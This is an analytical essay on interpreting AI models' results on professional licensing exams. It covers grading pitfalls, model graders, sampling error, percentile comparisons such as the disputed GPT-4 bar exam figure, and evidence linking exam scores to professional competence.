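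Software usually grades multiple-choice exams by searching the model's response for a letter. If the model doesn't answer in the expected form, the software may find no letter and mark the answer wrong.

This probably explains some very low scores in KokushiMD-10, the benchmark of ten Japanese healthcare exams. Liu and colleagues told the models to give only the answer, in a set format. The table shows four models' average points on two of the exams over five years.

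| Model | Medicine | Nursing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 433.4 | 263.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 353.4 | 195.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 2.4 | 8.4 |

GPT-4o's result means that the medical exam is worth at least 433 points. Most of its questions have one correct answer out of five, so random guessing would earn roughly a fifth of those points, or more than 80, though questions that require two or more correct choices would lower that figure a little. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 11. Ignorance is unlikely to explain a score that low, and GPT-3.5 answered about 60% of medical licensing questions correctly in the studies that Nouri and colleagues pooled. QwQ-32B-Preview earned less than a hundredth as many points in medicine as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size from the same company. QwQ-32B-Preview is a reasoning model that tends to think at length before answering,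 so it may well have ignored the instruction to give only the answer.

Another six models scored zero on all 50 papers. Liu and colleagues report that 21 of 33 models failed every exam, but that count includes both models that didn't know enough to pass and models whose answers the software couldn't read.

An official exam gives no credit for a missing answer, so counting unreadable answers as wrong follows the rules. But the number of unreadable answers can depend on the experiment. Three teams tested ChatGPT on nearly the same text-only Step 1 questions within a few months. Under strict scoring, Kung and colleagues got only 36%, because about a third of the answers were unclear. Yaneva and colleagues applied an equally strict rule and got between 67% and 70%, and they cite a third team's figure of 64%. The first result is a clear fail, while the other two look like passes. OpenAI may have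 updated the model in between, or the teams may have entered the questions differently.

### Grading essays

Grading essays requires knowledge of the subject. Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model grade the essays using the marking criteria and a reference answer.

In the second part of the Polish exam, candidates have two hours to write a judgment in an invented case. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The official examiners marked the judgments by the three models. Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, using the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, which allowed a direct comparison with the examiners' marks.

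| Model | Official examiners | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish open model | 8 | 85 |

The examiners failed all three models, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. They disagreed most on the use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 points. The examiners gave every model zero because the models cited articles that don't exist or misapplied real ones, but GPT-4o gave each model 28. GPT-4o also gave similar scores to the best judgment and one that the examiners would have disqualified.

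The examiners admitted that the texts had looked sound at first. GPT-4.1's judgment resembled a real ruling, but when they read it closely, they found that it contained an invented legal problem. GPT-4o seems to have also taken the texts as sound, without later correcting that mistake. The experiment used only one case and a model grader that is now old. The examiners also presumably knew that they were marking machine-written work. This could have made them harsher, but it is unlikely to have lowered their marks by 50 points.

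BenGER, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gives a more favourable picture of a newer grader. Nagl and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini mark 45 case solutions written by people, models or people using AI. Three human reviewers also marked each solution without knowing who had written it. On average, the model was as strict as the reviewers. Its mark for a typical solution differed from their mean by 10.8 points out of 100, while the highest and lowest human marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart. Its pass and fail decisions agreed with the reviewers' at a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

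Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the model could replace a human reviewer. They used the mark given by each task's author as the reference and checked whether the model or the reviewer came closer to it, with a small allowance in the model's favour. GPT-5.4-mini did at least as well as three of the five reviewers on essays written by people, but matched none of them on essays written by language models. The other five model graders also did worse on machine-written essays. The sample is small, but machine-written essays are the kind a benchmark's grader has to mark.

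The six graders ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order, although some were stricter than others. They are therefore useful for comparing models, but less reliable for judging whether a model passes, because a grader that is ten points too generous can pass every model without changing the order. GPT-5.4-mini, as grader, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a passing score on 83% of 579 published German exam cases, with an average of 62 points against a pass mark of 50. This 12-point margin is not much larger than the grader's typical error on a single essay. The 83% pass rate is more reliable than any single pass, provided that the grader has no general bias towards machine-written work.

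### Applying the official rule

After grading the answers, researchers can apply the authority's rule. Most of the Korean licences require an average of at least 60% and at least 40% in every subject. The table shows results for some of the models that Hong and colleagues tested. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

| Model | Questions correct | Exams passed, out of 14 |
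|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.09% | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 77.70% | 12 |
| o3 | 73.60% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.99% | 10 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 68.10% | 4 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, with thinking | 67.67% | 6 |

In three places in the table, a model with a lower score passed more exams than the one above it.

o1 passed two fewer exams than Claude because it did poorly in law and fell below a subject floor on another exam. On the lawyers' exam, which has a single cut of 54.2%, Claude passed with 56.0% and o1 failed with 49.3%. Neither model passed the exams for accountants or for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents. o1 failed one other exam. It averaged above 60% on all the remaining exams, so it must have missed a subject floor. o1 scored higher than Claude on all five health exams, but Claude passed all five.

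Claude failed the accountancy exam with an average of 78.9%, far above the required 60%, so it must have scored below the 40% minimum in at least one subject. On the pharmacists' exam, o3-mini, Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Maverick all scored above 85% but failed because of a subject on Korean law. A benchmark that reports only the average would hide these failures. The subject minimum exists because a pharmacist who knows the chemistry but not the rules on dispensing could still do harm.

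### The stages left out

Candidates for many Korean licences also have to pass a second or third stage with written answers. Hong and colleagues left those stages out because they collected only multiple-choice questions. Claude therefore passed 12 multiple-choice exams, which for some professions are only the first step to a licence. The lawyers' exam is especially hard to score on multiple-choice questions alone, because its pass mark of 900 points out of 1,660 applies to the whole exam, including the written papers.

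The Polish results suggest how much a multiple-choice score can miss. Bielik answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 74%, but got only 8 points out of 100 for the judgment it wrote. Karp and colleagues cite a similar result from Brazil, where models did well enough on the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam to advance but wrote incomplete or incoherent legal documents in the second stage. The German and Thai results show that newer models write better legal essays, but nobody could have learned that from multiple-choice scores alone.

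The reactor operators' exam has the same limitation. The exam papers in the reactor study cover only general engineering knowledge. An operator also has to pass an operating test and a written exam about a specific plant.

### Why 60% isn't the American pass mark

Many studies treat 60% as a pass on the US medical exam. Candidates typically need roughly that percentage to pass, according to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*. The actual pass mark is a score on an equated scale, such as 218 for the second part.

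Suppose that a pass mark of 218 corresponds to 58% on a hard version of the exam and 65% on an easy one. A model that scores 61% would pass on the hard version but fail on the easy one. A researcher using practice questions can't tell which version they resemble without data on how real candidates answered each question.

Yaneva and colleagues had that data. They gave ChatGPT all 377 official sample questions three times, in a new session each time.

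| Part of the exam | Questions | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 120 | 60.8% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Step 2 CK | 120 | 70.8% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| Step 3 | 137 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 63.5% |

The sample questions for the first two steps were about as hard as the real exam, so Yaneva and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's performance on those steps was consistent with passing. They didn't extend this conclusion to Step 3. Its sample questions were noticeably easier than the real ones, so a score of 60% on them is equivalent to less than 60% on the real exam. The real Step 3 also includes simulated cases, which ChatGPT didn't attempt.

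ChatGPT answered 76 of the questions (20%) correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. On Step 3, a single run could have given a score above or below 60%.

Yaneva and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between how hard a question was for people and how hard it was for ChatGPT, about 0.2 for the first two parts and almost zero for Step 3. This is a problem for equating, which assumes that the questions' relative difficulty is the same for everyone who takes the exam. Even with the secret data, an examiner who converted ChatGPT's answers into a scaled score would be using an adjustment designed for people.

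### Sampling error

A model's score depends partly on the luck of which questions it gets, just as a human candidate's does. If the model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

A score of 64% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. A pass mark of 60% is less than one standard error below that score. A rough 95% range for the model's true accuracy is 55% to 73%, so the model may well be below the standard. If the model had the same score on about 580 questions, the pass mark would be two standard errors below it.

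The exams in KMMLU-Pro have between 109 and 288 questions each. Claude scored 56.0% on the lawyers' exam, or 84 correct answers out of 150, and would have failed with 81. The standard error on that score is about four percentage points, so Claude's total of 12 passes could easily have been 11.

Subject floors are even more sensitive to luck, because each one depends on only a few questions. For example, an exam might have five subjects of 20 questions each, with a floor of 40% in each subject and a required average of 60%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% in four subjects and 45% in the fifth has an expected average of 73%, well above the requirement. It needs eight correct answers out of 20 to clear the floor in its weak subject. Under the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of correct answers, it has about a 25% chance of getting seven or fewer. It would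 then fail the exam, even though its true accuracy is above the floor in every subject.

A second model with a true accuracy of 70% in all five subjects would fail only about 2% of the time, even though its average is lower. Dropping image questions raises the first model's chance of failing, because it leaves fewer questions in some subjects.

### One sitting or many

A candidate passes or fails a single exam, but researchers often combine several years of questions into one average. In the reactor study, researchers scored 14 exams separately, seven for each of the two main types of American reactor. A pass required 80%, and the NRC doesn't allow rounding up. A version of the model failed one exam with 39 of 49 questions correct, or 79.6%.

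Gemma passed none of the 14 exam papers without fine-tuning. The researchers then tried five fine-tuned versions, most of which could also look up passages in engineering handbooks. The best version passed eight papers, and the others passed four or five each. The best version's result probably overstates its ability somewhat, because it was picked from the five after the results were known.

The combined averages would have been misleading for that version. It scored 80.2% on the questions for pressurised water reactors and 79.3% on those for boiling water reactors, which looks like a pass and a narrow fail. But it passed only three of the seven pressurised water papers, and five of the seven boiling water papers. One paper, on which it scored 68%, pulled down the boiling water average.

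With about 50 questions per exam paper, the 95% margin of error is around plus or minus 11 percentage points, so a single result is weak evidence. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, or roughly eight papers out of 14. The best version's record is what one would expect from a model whose true accuracy equals the pass mark.

The researchers don't claim that their model can pass the exam, and they note that nobody would call a person who passed eight of 14 sittings reliably qualified. But the NRC never saw 14 results for one person. A human candidate with the model's ability would have taken one exam and, more likely than not, passed it.

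## Where does the pass mark fall among human candidates?

A pass mark's percentile is the share of candidates who score below it. On an exam with one overall mark and no minimum scores for individual subjects, this equals the failure rate. A model that barely passes has outscored that share of candidates, which can range from almost none to most of them.

### An exam that nearly everyone passes

The pass mark for Step 2 CK, the USMLE's written test of clinical knowledge, is about two standard deviations below the mean score of first-time takers from accredited US and Canadian medical schools. These students averaged 249 in 2023–24, with a standard deviation of 15 (USMLE, 2024), and 250 the following year (USMLE, *Step 2 CK Score Report*, 2026). USMLE raised the pass mark to 218 in July 2025.

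Kaplan's *Passing the USMLE*, a guide from a test-preparation company, reproduces a newer edition of the percentile table. The two editions differ little.

| Score | Percentile, July 2021 to June 2024 | Percentile, July 2022 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 215 | 2 | 2 |
| 220 | 4 | 4 |
| 230 | 12 | 10 |
| 240 | 26 | 24 |
| 250 | 50 | 47 |
| 260 | 76 | 74 |
| 270 | 95 | 94 |

A model that just passed, with a score of 218, would therefore have outscored about 3% of these students. A model that scored 240 would pass by 22 points, but about three-quarters of the students would have done at least as well.

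Percentiles in the middle of the table are less precise than they look. USMLE advises that two candidates probably differ in ability if their scores are at least two standard errors of difference apart, or about 16 points. Scores of 240 and 255 are only 15 points apart, yet they fall at the 24th and 60th percentiles. A model's percentile is even less certain, because researchers can only estimate its scaled score from practice questions.

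A low failure rate doesn't make Step 2 CK an easy exam. Medical schools have already selected these students and taught them for years, and most have passed Step 1. USMLE's *Performance Data* shows that other groups did worse on the same questions in 2024–25, when the pass mark was still 214.

| Candidates for Step 2 CK | Number tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| US schools granting the MD degree, first attempt | 22,249 | 2% |
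| US schools granting the DO (osteopathic) degree, first attempt | 5,025 | 4% |
| Schools outside the US, first attempt | 16,186 | 10% |
| US schools granting the MD degree, repeat attempt | 440 | 30% |
| Schools outside the US, repeat attempt | 1,762 | 36% |

About 7% of all candidates failed. The pass mark was at the 36th percentile among repeaters but the 2nd percentile in another group, so a writer could make a bare pass sound more impressive by comparing it only with repeaters.

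### Exams that most candidates fail

*Performance evaluation of GPT-4o on South Korean national exams* includes a qualifying exam for energy management engineers that only 29% of people pass. GPT-4o took it five times and averaged 80.6 points, with a low of 78, against a pass mark of 60. Its average in its weakest subject was 68, well above the minimum of 40. It very probably scored higher than nearly all the 71% who fail, but the pass rate alone can't show how it compares with the 29% who pass.

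Candidates also found the mock bar exam in Thailand hard, averaging 12.04 out of 30. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that only 15 of the 42 candidates reached the pass mark of 15, which puts that mark at the 64th percentile. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, one point above the pass mark, and so outscored at least 27 of the 42. A narrow pass on Step 2 CK would not place a model above most candidates.

The two best models scored 20, within a point of the best human. That is a strong result against people who were preparing for the real exam, but 42 volunteers are a small sample. Larger groups tend to have higher top scores, so a few hundred candidates would probably have included someone well above 21. The volunteers also had no licence at stake, and they answered three questions on one area of law, whereas a real session has ten. The examiners, who were practising legal professionals, wrote the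 questions and reference answers but didn't sit the exam.

A high failure rate can mean that the standard is high or that the candidates are weak. In Illinois, 68% of candidates passed a recent July bar exam and 43% passed in February. The rates differed because different people took the exam, not because the state had made it harder. This difference in candidates was central to the best-known dispute about a model's exam result.

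### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, tested an early version of GPT-4 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use. The exam is worth 400 points, half from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from eight written tasks. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while students averaged 68%, and it scored about 297 points in total. In the vast majority of states that use the exam, 270 is enough to pass.

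When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it placed the model in the top 10% of bar exam takers. The company's technical report explains how it calculated percentiles for other exams but gives no source for this one. The researchers' draft paper, from the same month, gives the percentile only in a footnote, where they note that a chart from a recent sitting would put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. There is no official figure because the NCBE, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles for it.

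Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected to the chart because it came from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were retaking the exam. The median score on the February chart is about 264, below the usual pass mark, compared with about 282 in July.

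Martínez then compared GPT-4's reported score of 298 with other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimated) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed (estimated) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

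Every row uses the same GPT-4 score. That score was outstanding compared with people who had mostly failed before, but slightly below the middle compared with people who had just qualified as lawyers. These groups are easy to confuse. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported the results for candidates who had passed as if they applied to everyone taking the exam for the first time.

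### Calculating a percentile among those who passed

Suppose F(x) is the share of all candidates who score below x, and c is the pass mark. The share of successful candidates who score below x is then:

(F(x) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c))

The top of the fraction is the share of candidates who passed but scored below x. The bottom is the share who passed.

To use the formula, Martínez needed the distribution of scores among first-time candidates, which nobody publishes. The NCBE gives their average on the multiple-choice half, 143.8, and scales the written half to match, so Martínez doubled that average to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. Martínez also assumed that scores follow a normal curve, and calculated its standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. For example, if 27% of candidates score below New York's pass mark of 266, then 266 is 0.61 standard deviations below the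 mean. That gap is 21.6 points, so one standard deviation is about 35 points.

A standard deviation of 35 also fits the percentiles that Martínez published. With a score of 298 and a pass mark of 270:

- F(298) is 0.617, because 298 is 0.30 standard deviations above the mean.
- F(270) is 0.308, because 270 is 0.50 standard deviations below it.
- (0.617 − 0.308) / (1 − 0.308) = 0.309 / 0.692 = 0.45.

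GPT-4 was therefore at about the 45th percentile of those who passed. A standard deviation of 34 would make it the 46th. The paper's results section also gives 45, but its abstract gives 48, probably because the score was rounded to 300, for which the same calculation gives 48.

Comparing a model only with successful candidates lowers its percentile more on exams that fail more people. A model at the 80th percentile of all candidates would be at the 79th percentile of successful ones if 3% fail, as on Step 2 CK, but at the 31st if 71% fail, as on the Korean engineering exam. A model that scores exactly the pass mark is at the 0th percentile of successful candidates on any exam.

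### How firm are the corrected figures?

The July percentile is the most reliable of the corrections because it comes directly from a published chart. The estimates for first-time and successful candidates are less certain because they combine a national average with one state's pass rate. Katz and colleagues put the first-time failure rate at roughly one in five, but on the curve above, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270. If only 20% scored below 270, the standard deviation would be about 21, and GPT-4 would be at the 61st percentile of those who passed.

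That curve is almost certainly too narrow. Martínez's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 17.5 on each half of the exam. The total could have a standard deviation as low as 21 only if people who did well on one half tended to do badly on the other. An estimate in the forties or low fifties is more plausible, but the evidence doesn't support treating 45 as exact.

The figure of 15 for the written tasks is less reliable. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on that half. The halves don't have separate pass marks, so some people pass with a poor written score and a strong multiple-choice score. Martínez acknowledges that treating 135 as a pass mark for each half is implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to cancel out, though it isn't clear that they would. Including the successful candidates with poor written scores would probably raise GPT-4's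 rank somewhat, but it would still be well below the middle.

GPT-4's written score of 140 is also uncertain. Official graders train on a common set of essays and use a detailed marking guide. GPT-4's answers were graded by lawyers from the research team, who compared them with "representative good answers" that Maryland released without their marks. Independent lawyers later marked samples without knowing the source and gave scores at least as high, but they don't appear to have had the official guide or training either. If the true score was nine points lower, GPT-4's written work would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates and below the 5th percentile of those who passed, though GPT-4 would still have passed the exam as a whole.

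Martínez reran the multiple-choice half and confirmed the original score of 158, but found that the score varied with the prompt. A bare request to answer the question gave a score of about 150, which is at the 48th percentile among people who passed. A prompt with worked examples gave about 164, which is at the 82nd.

### The original researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with pre-pandemic candidates, who had probably learned more than later ones. They also said the final version of their paper would correct misunderstandings. OpenAI responded to Live Science by citing a page of the technical report, where the relevant line names the teams that ran the exam.

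Neither of the researchers' reasons answers the main objection. The July chart that Martínez used dates from 2018, so those candidates also studied before the pandemic. Discarding high essay scores might make 297 an underestimate, but on the July chart GPT-4 would have needed about 320 to reach the 90th percentile. The researchers were right that GPT-4 had passed, and they had mentioned the percentile only briefly. OpenAI emphasized the percentile far more than a single February chart justified.

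Live Science quotes Martínez as saying that the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who pass if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. That seems right, but Martínez's estimate leaves out people who fail in July and pass in February, who also become lawyers. Repeaters tend to score lower, so including them would probably raise GPT-4's relative standing a little.

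### When the failures are missing

For some exams, nobody can look up where the pass mark falls among candidates, because the records leave out the people who failed. Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*. They tested 13 models on 520 multiple-choice questions about the code, which sets out how to classify, pack and separate hazardous cargo at sea. The questions came from online courses run by NCB Hazcheck, where several of the researchers work.

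The company's platform has a pass mark of 75% and doesn't record scores below it. People can retake a test as often as they like. The average of all recorded attempts was 88.4%. Counting only each person's first recorded attempt at each test lowered the average to 87.7%, but this still left out failed attempts.

Thomas and colleagues estimated the missing scores from the scores they had. They treated perfect scores as a separate group because about 11% of the people who passed had one. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the scores from 75% up to just under 100%, and extended it below 75%. The curve implied that about 21% of scores were missing. Including these lowered the average to 83.8%.

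The estimated average of 83.8% depends on the shape of the curve. It requires the missing scores to average about 69%, which means that most people who failed only just failed. If many of them instead clicked through the test without reading it, the true average is lower. Thomas and colleagues describe the estimate as approximate and dependent on their model.

The correction didn't change which models beat the human average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 94% and 96%, depending on how much it reasoned, and GPT-5.5 scored about 90% when it reasoned at all. Both beat even the uncorrected average of 88.4%. GPT-5.5's lead grows from about two points to more than six against the reconstructed average. Another four set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, passed with scores between 75% and 80%, below the human average on either calculation.

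The model and human scores aren't quite comparable. The researchers weighted the models' scores towards the topics where mistakes are most dangerous, but they don't say they did the same for the human scores. The people also took each test straight after the relevant lesson, which presumably helped them.

### Candidates and practitioners

Thomas and colleagues call their average a "human practitioner baseline", but they don't know how experienced the people on the courses were, who included both newcomers seeking a first certificate and experienced staff renewing one. All answered from memory, whereas someone preparing a real shipment would look up the rules. The researchers expect practitioners to be considerably more accurate at work than on the test, and note that any error at work breaches the regulations.

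Martínez similarly labels the people who passed the bar exam "qualified attorneys". They were qualified, or about to be, but they took the exam after months of revision and before they had practised. A lawyer with twenty years' experience may have forgotten much of what the exam covers and learned a great deal that it leaves out. The Uniform Bar Exam, for example, doesn't test the law of any particular state, though clients need advice on it. A percentile among candidates therefore doesn't show how practising lawyers would do on the same questions.

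Licensing exam candidates are beginners. A model that scored at their 99th percentile would have outscored almost everyone trying to enter the profession, but it would not have been compared with the people who train them.

The incentive to score well above the pass mark also varies between exams. As Martínez points out, a lawyer gains little professionally from doing so on the bar exam. Someone who can count on 280 may reasonably stop studying, so GPT-4's rank among successful candidates partly reflects how much they studied beyond what they needed to pass. Medical students have a stronger incentive, because hospitals use Step 2 CK scores to choose trainees. Kaplan tells students to aim for at least 256, which is 38 points above the pass mark, if they want a competitive chance at their first choice.

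## Does passing the exam show competence at the job?

A percentile compares a model with the people who took the same exam. Patients and clients want to know whether whoever passed can do the work. The psychometrician Michael Kane broke the reasoning from exam answers to that conclusion into four steps, so that researchers can check each one separately. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, names them:

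1. Scoring: the examiner turns the candidate's answers into a score.
2. Generalisation: the examiner treats the score as a measure of how the candidate would do across the whole field that the exam covers.
3. Extrapolation: the examiner treats that knowledge as a sign of how the candidate will perform in real work.
4. Implications: the authority uses the conclusion to make a decision, such as granting a licence.

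Suppose a medical graduate answers 210 of 280 questions correctly. That score justifies a licence only if four assumptions all hold: the answer key is right, the questions represent the rest of medicine, the graduate can apply that knowledge on the ward, and this much knowledge is enough to practise safely. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, warns that any of these assumptions might be unjustified.

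For people, the first two steps are fairly secure on a multiple-choice exam. Software marks everyone's answers the same way, and examiners know roughly how much a score would change with a different set of questions. Essays are weaker at both steps, as the disagreements among German graders showed. Extrapolation is the hardest step to check, because researchers have to follow candidates into their careers and find a way to measure how well they work.

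### Exam scores and patients' deaths

The best evidence concerns doctors in the United States. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) examined 60,958 hospital stays for heart attacks or heart failure in Pennsylvania between 2003 and 2009. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all graduated from medical schools abroad and taken Step 2 CK. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, mortality was 0.2% lower for each extra point the doctor had scored, or 4% lower for each standard deviation (then about 20 points). These are relative differences, so a risk of death 4% lower than 10% is 9.6%.

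In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) included doctors who trained in the United States. They analysed 150,907 patients with five common conditions, such as pneumonia and stroke, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals. They combined each doctor's results on the parts of the exam into one score. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient would die in hospital (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). About 2.7% of the patients died, so the difference is between one and two deaths per 1,000 patients. The study was done within the organisation that develops the exam, which has an interest in the result.

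The exam leaves most of the variation in deaths unexplained. Abulela and colleagues attributed about 5% of the variation to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals. They also found that patients of foreign-trained doctors had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American-trained doctors with the same exam scores. The exam doesn't measure whatever causes this gap, which is about as large as the gap associated with a difference of three standard deviations in exam score.

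Doctors with high scores might get better results simply because they work in better hospitals. To account for this, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors within the same hospital. It covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. The doctors had all taken the internal medicine certification exam, which comes after the licensing exam. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on that exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. At 30 days, the gap was 3.5%.

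Gray and colleagues also had the ratings that supervisors gave each doctor at the end of training. These ratings predicted none of the outcomes, even though the supervisors had watched the doctors work for years. The written exam was a better predictor of whether patients survived.

### Discipline and the missing failures

Disciplinary records let researchers study far more doctors. *Exploring the Relationships Between USMLE Performance and Disciplinary Action in Practice* (Cuddy, Young and colleagues, 2017) covered 164,725 graduates of American medical schools. State medical boards had taken action against 2,205 of them (1.3%). The odds of an action fell by about a quarter for each standard deviation increase in Step 2 CK score (odds ratio 0.75, interval 0.70 to 0.80). Step 1 scores did not improve the prediction after accounting for Step 2 CK. Step 1 concentrates on basic science, so this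 result is consistent with exams predicting practice better when their content is closer to it.

A strong statistical relationship can still be a poor guide to an individual doctor. If the odds ratio is applied to the average rate of 1.3%, a doctor who scored two standard deviations below the mean has about a 2.3% chance of an action. Nearly 98% of these doctors would have a clean record.

*An Examination of the Associations Among USMLE Step 3 Scores* found an effect in the same direction among 275,392 doctors, for both multiple-choice questions and simulated cases. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked official sanctions to poor results on two postgraduate exams, including the MRCP(UK). It also notes that Norcini and colleagues imply causation without discussing it directly. A conscientious doctor may both study harder and check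 prescriptions more carefully, so exam results could identify good doctors even if the exam's content mattered little.

Regulators want to know whether having a licensing exam improves care, but there is little evidence on this. The UK's General Medical Council commissioned a review while it was planning a national licensing exam. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) found 73 relevant papers, only 24 of which contained any evidence about validity. Exam results correlated with some patient outcomes and with complaints, but nobody had shown that introducing an exam made doctors better. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* counted 92 relevant studies of doctors in training since the early 1990s and called this insufficient, given how important the exams are.

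All of these studies leave out people who never passed, because they can't get a licence and so have no patients to study. The studies show that higher scores go with better care among licensed doctors, but they don't show that care becomes unsafe just below the pass mark. Since July 2025, a doctor who scores 218 passes and one who scores 214 fails. If the slope that Norcini and colleagues found still applied, the first doctor's patients would have 0.8% lower mortality than the second's, a difference too small for any patient to notice.

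### Two studies of lawyers

Research on lawyers is scarcer, and its findings conflict. Nevada's bar examiners helped run a study of the state's lawyers with one to five years' experience, and about 37% of the 1,414 eligible lawyers took part. Supervisors, colleagues and judges rated them on five abilities, including legal reasoning, spotting the relevant facts and writing persuasively. David Faigman, a law school dean, and Richard Trachok, the chair of the examiners, summarise the study in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023).

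Scores on both the multiple-choice and written sections had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. The judges' ratings alone correlated modestly with scores on the written sections. Faigman and Trachok conclude that the profession was wrong to rely on the bar exam as its only measure of minimum competence.

A California study from 1980 reached nearly the opposite result. *Does the bar exam adequately test prospective lawyers' minimum competence?*, an article on the law blog Excess of Democracy, describes the study, in which 485 people who had just taken the state's bar exam spent two more days on simulated cases. Each represented the plaintiff in one case and the defendant in another. Actors played the clients and witnesses. The candidates conducted interviews, planned how to obtain evidence, wrote briefs and cross-examined witnesses.

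The candidates' results correlated with their bar exam scores about as strongly as the exam's essay and multiple-choice halves correlated with each other. A panel of 25 lawyers, judges and professors then spent more than two days assessing 18 of the candidates. The panel's line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory work agreed with the exam's pass mark. Eighteen is a very small sample, but hardly anyone else has attempted this comparison.

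Part of the disagreement is probably statistical. The Nevada lawyers had all passed, while the California sample presumably included people who went on to fail. Removing the weakest candidates narrows the range of scores, which lowers the correlation. If scores follow a normal curve and 31% of candidates fail, a correlation of 0.5 among all candidates becomes about 0.37 among those who pass, which is too small a drop to make a fairly strong relationship negligible.

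The studies also measured different things. California's simulation was another test, taken a month after the first by people still in the habit of taking tests. Nevada used opinions of real work, but supervisors' ratings in the study by Gray and colleagues had no relationship with patients' survival. A weak correlation between an exam and a rating may arise because the rating is a poor measure. The Nevada result is therefore weaker evidence against the bar exam than Faigman and Trachok suggest, although it doesn't support the exam.

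Disciplinary records are another measure of lawyers' competence that doesn't depend on ratings. In *Bar Exam Scores and Lawyer Discipline* (2017), the law professors Robert Anderson and Derek Muller argued that bar exam scores are significantly related to the likelihood of discipline throughout a lawyer's career. They warned that lowering California's pass mark would probably lead to more malpractice and misconduct. California lowered it from 144 to 139 in 2020.

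Bar examiners respond to studies like Nevada's by saying that the exam is meant to check for minimum competence, not to predict success as a lawyer. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects the top scorer to become the best lawyer. But the claim that people below the pass mark aren't fit to practise also predicts how well they would do the job, so it needs evidence. By contrast, the medical examiners at USMLE welcomed research linking exam scores to lower mortality as support for the exam's role in licensing (*New Study*, 2023).

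The bar exam also leaves out much of what lawyers do. Berch (2017), writing in the bar examiners' magazine, lists research, interviewing and counselling among the skills it doesn't test. Licensing authorities can tolerate such gaps when the test-takers are people, because other requirements and ordinary human abilities partly fill them.

### Why the link may break for a model

Examiners already know that a person who passes a medical licensing exam has spent years in medical school, has examined real patients under supervision, and will do more supervised work before practising alone. The candidate can also notice that a patient looks frightened, remember what happened days earlier and ask a colleague for help. The exam tests almost none of this, and doesn't need to, because in people these abilities usually come with the knowledge.

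A spelling test works the same way. Someone who can spell "rhinoceros" in English can almost certainly order a coffee in English, so an employer could use spelling as a rough check on whether an applicant speaks the language. A spellchecker would get full marks but couldn't hold a conversation. Spelling predicts the ability to converse only in people, because they learn to spell a language while learning to use it.

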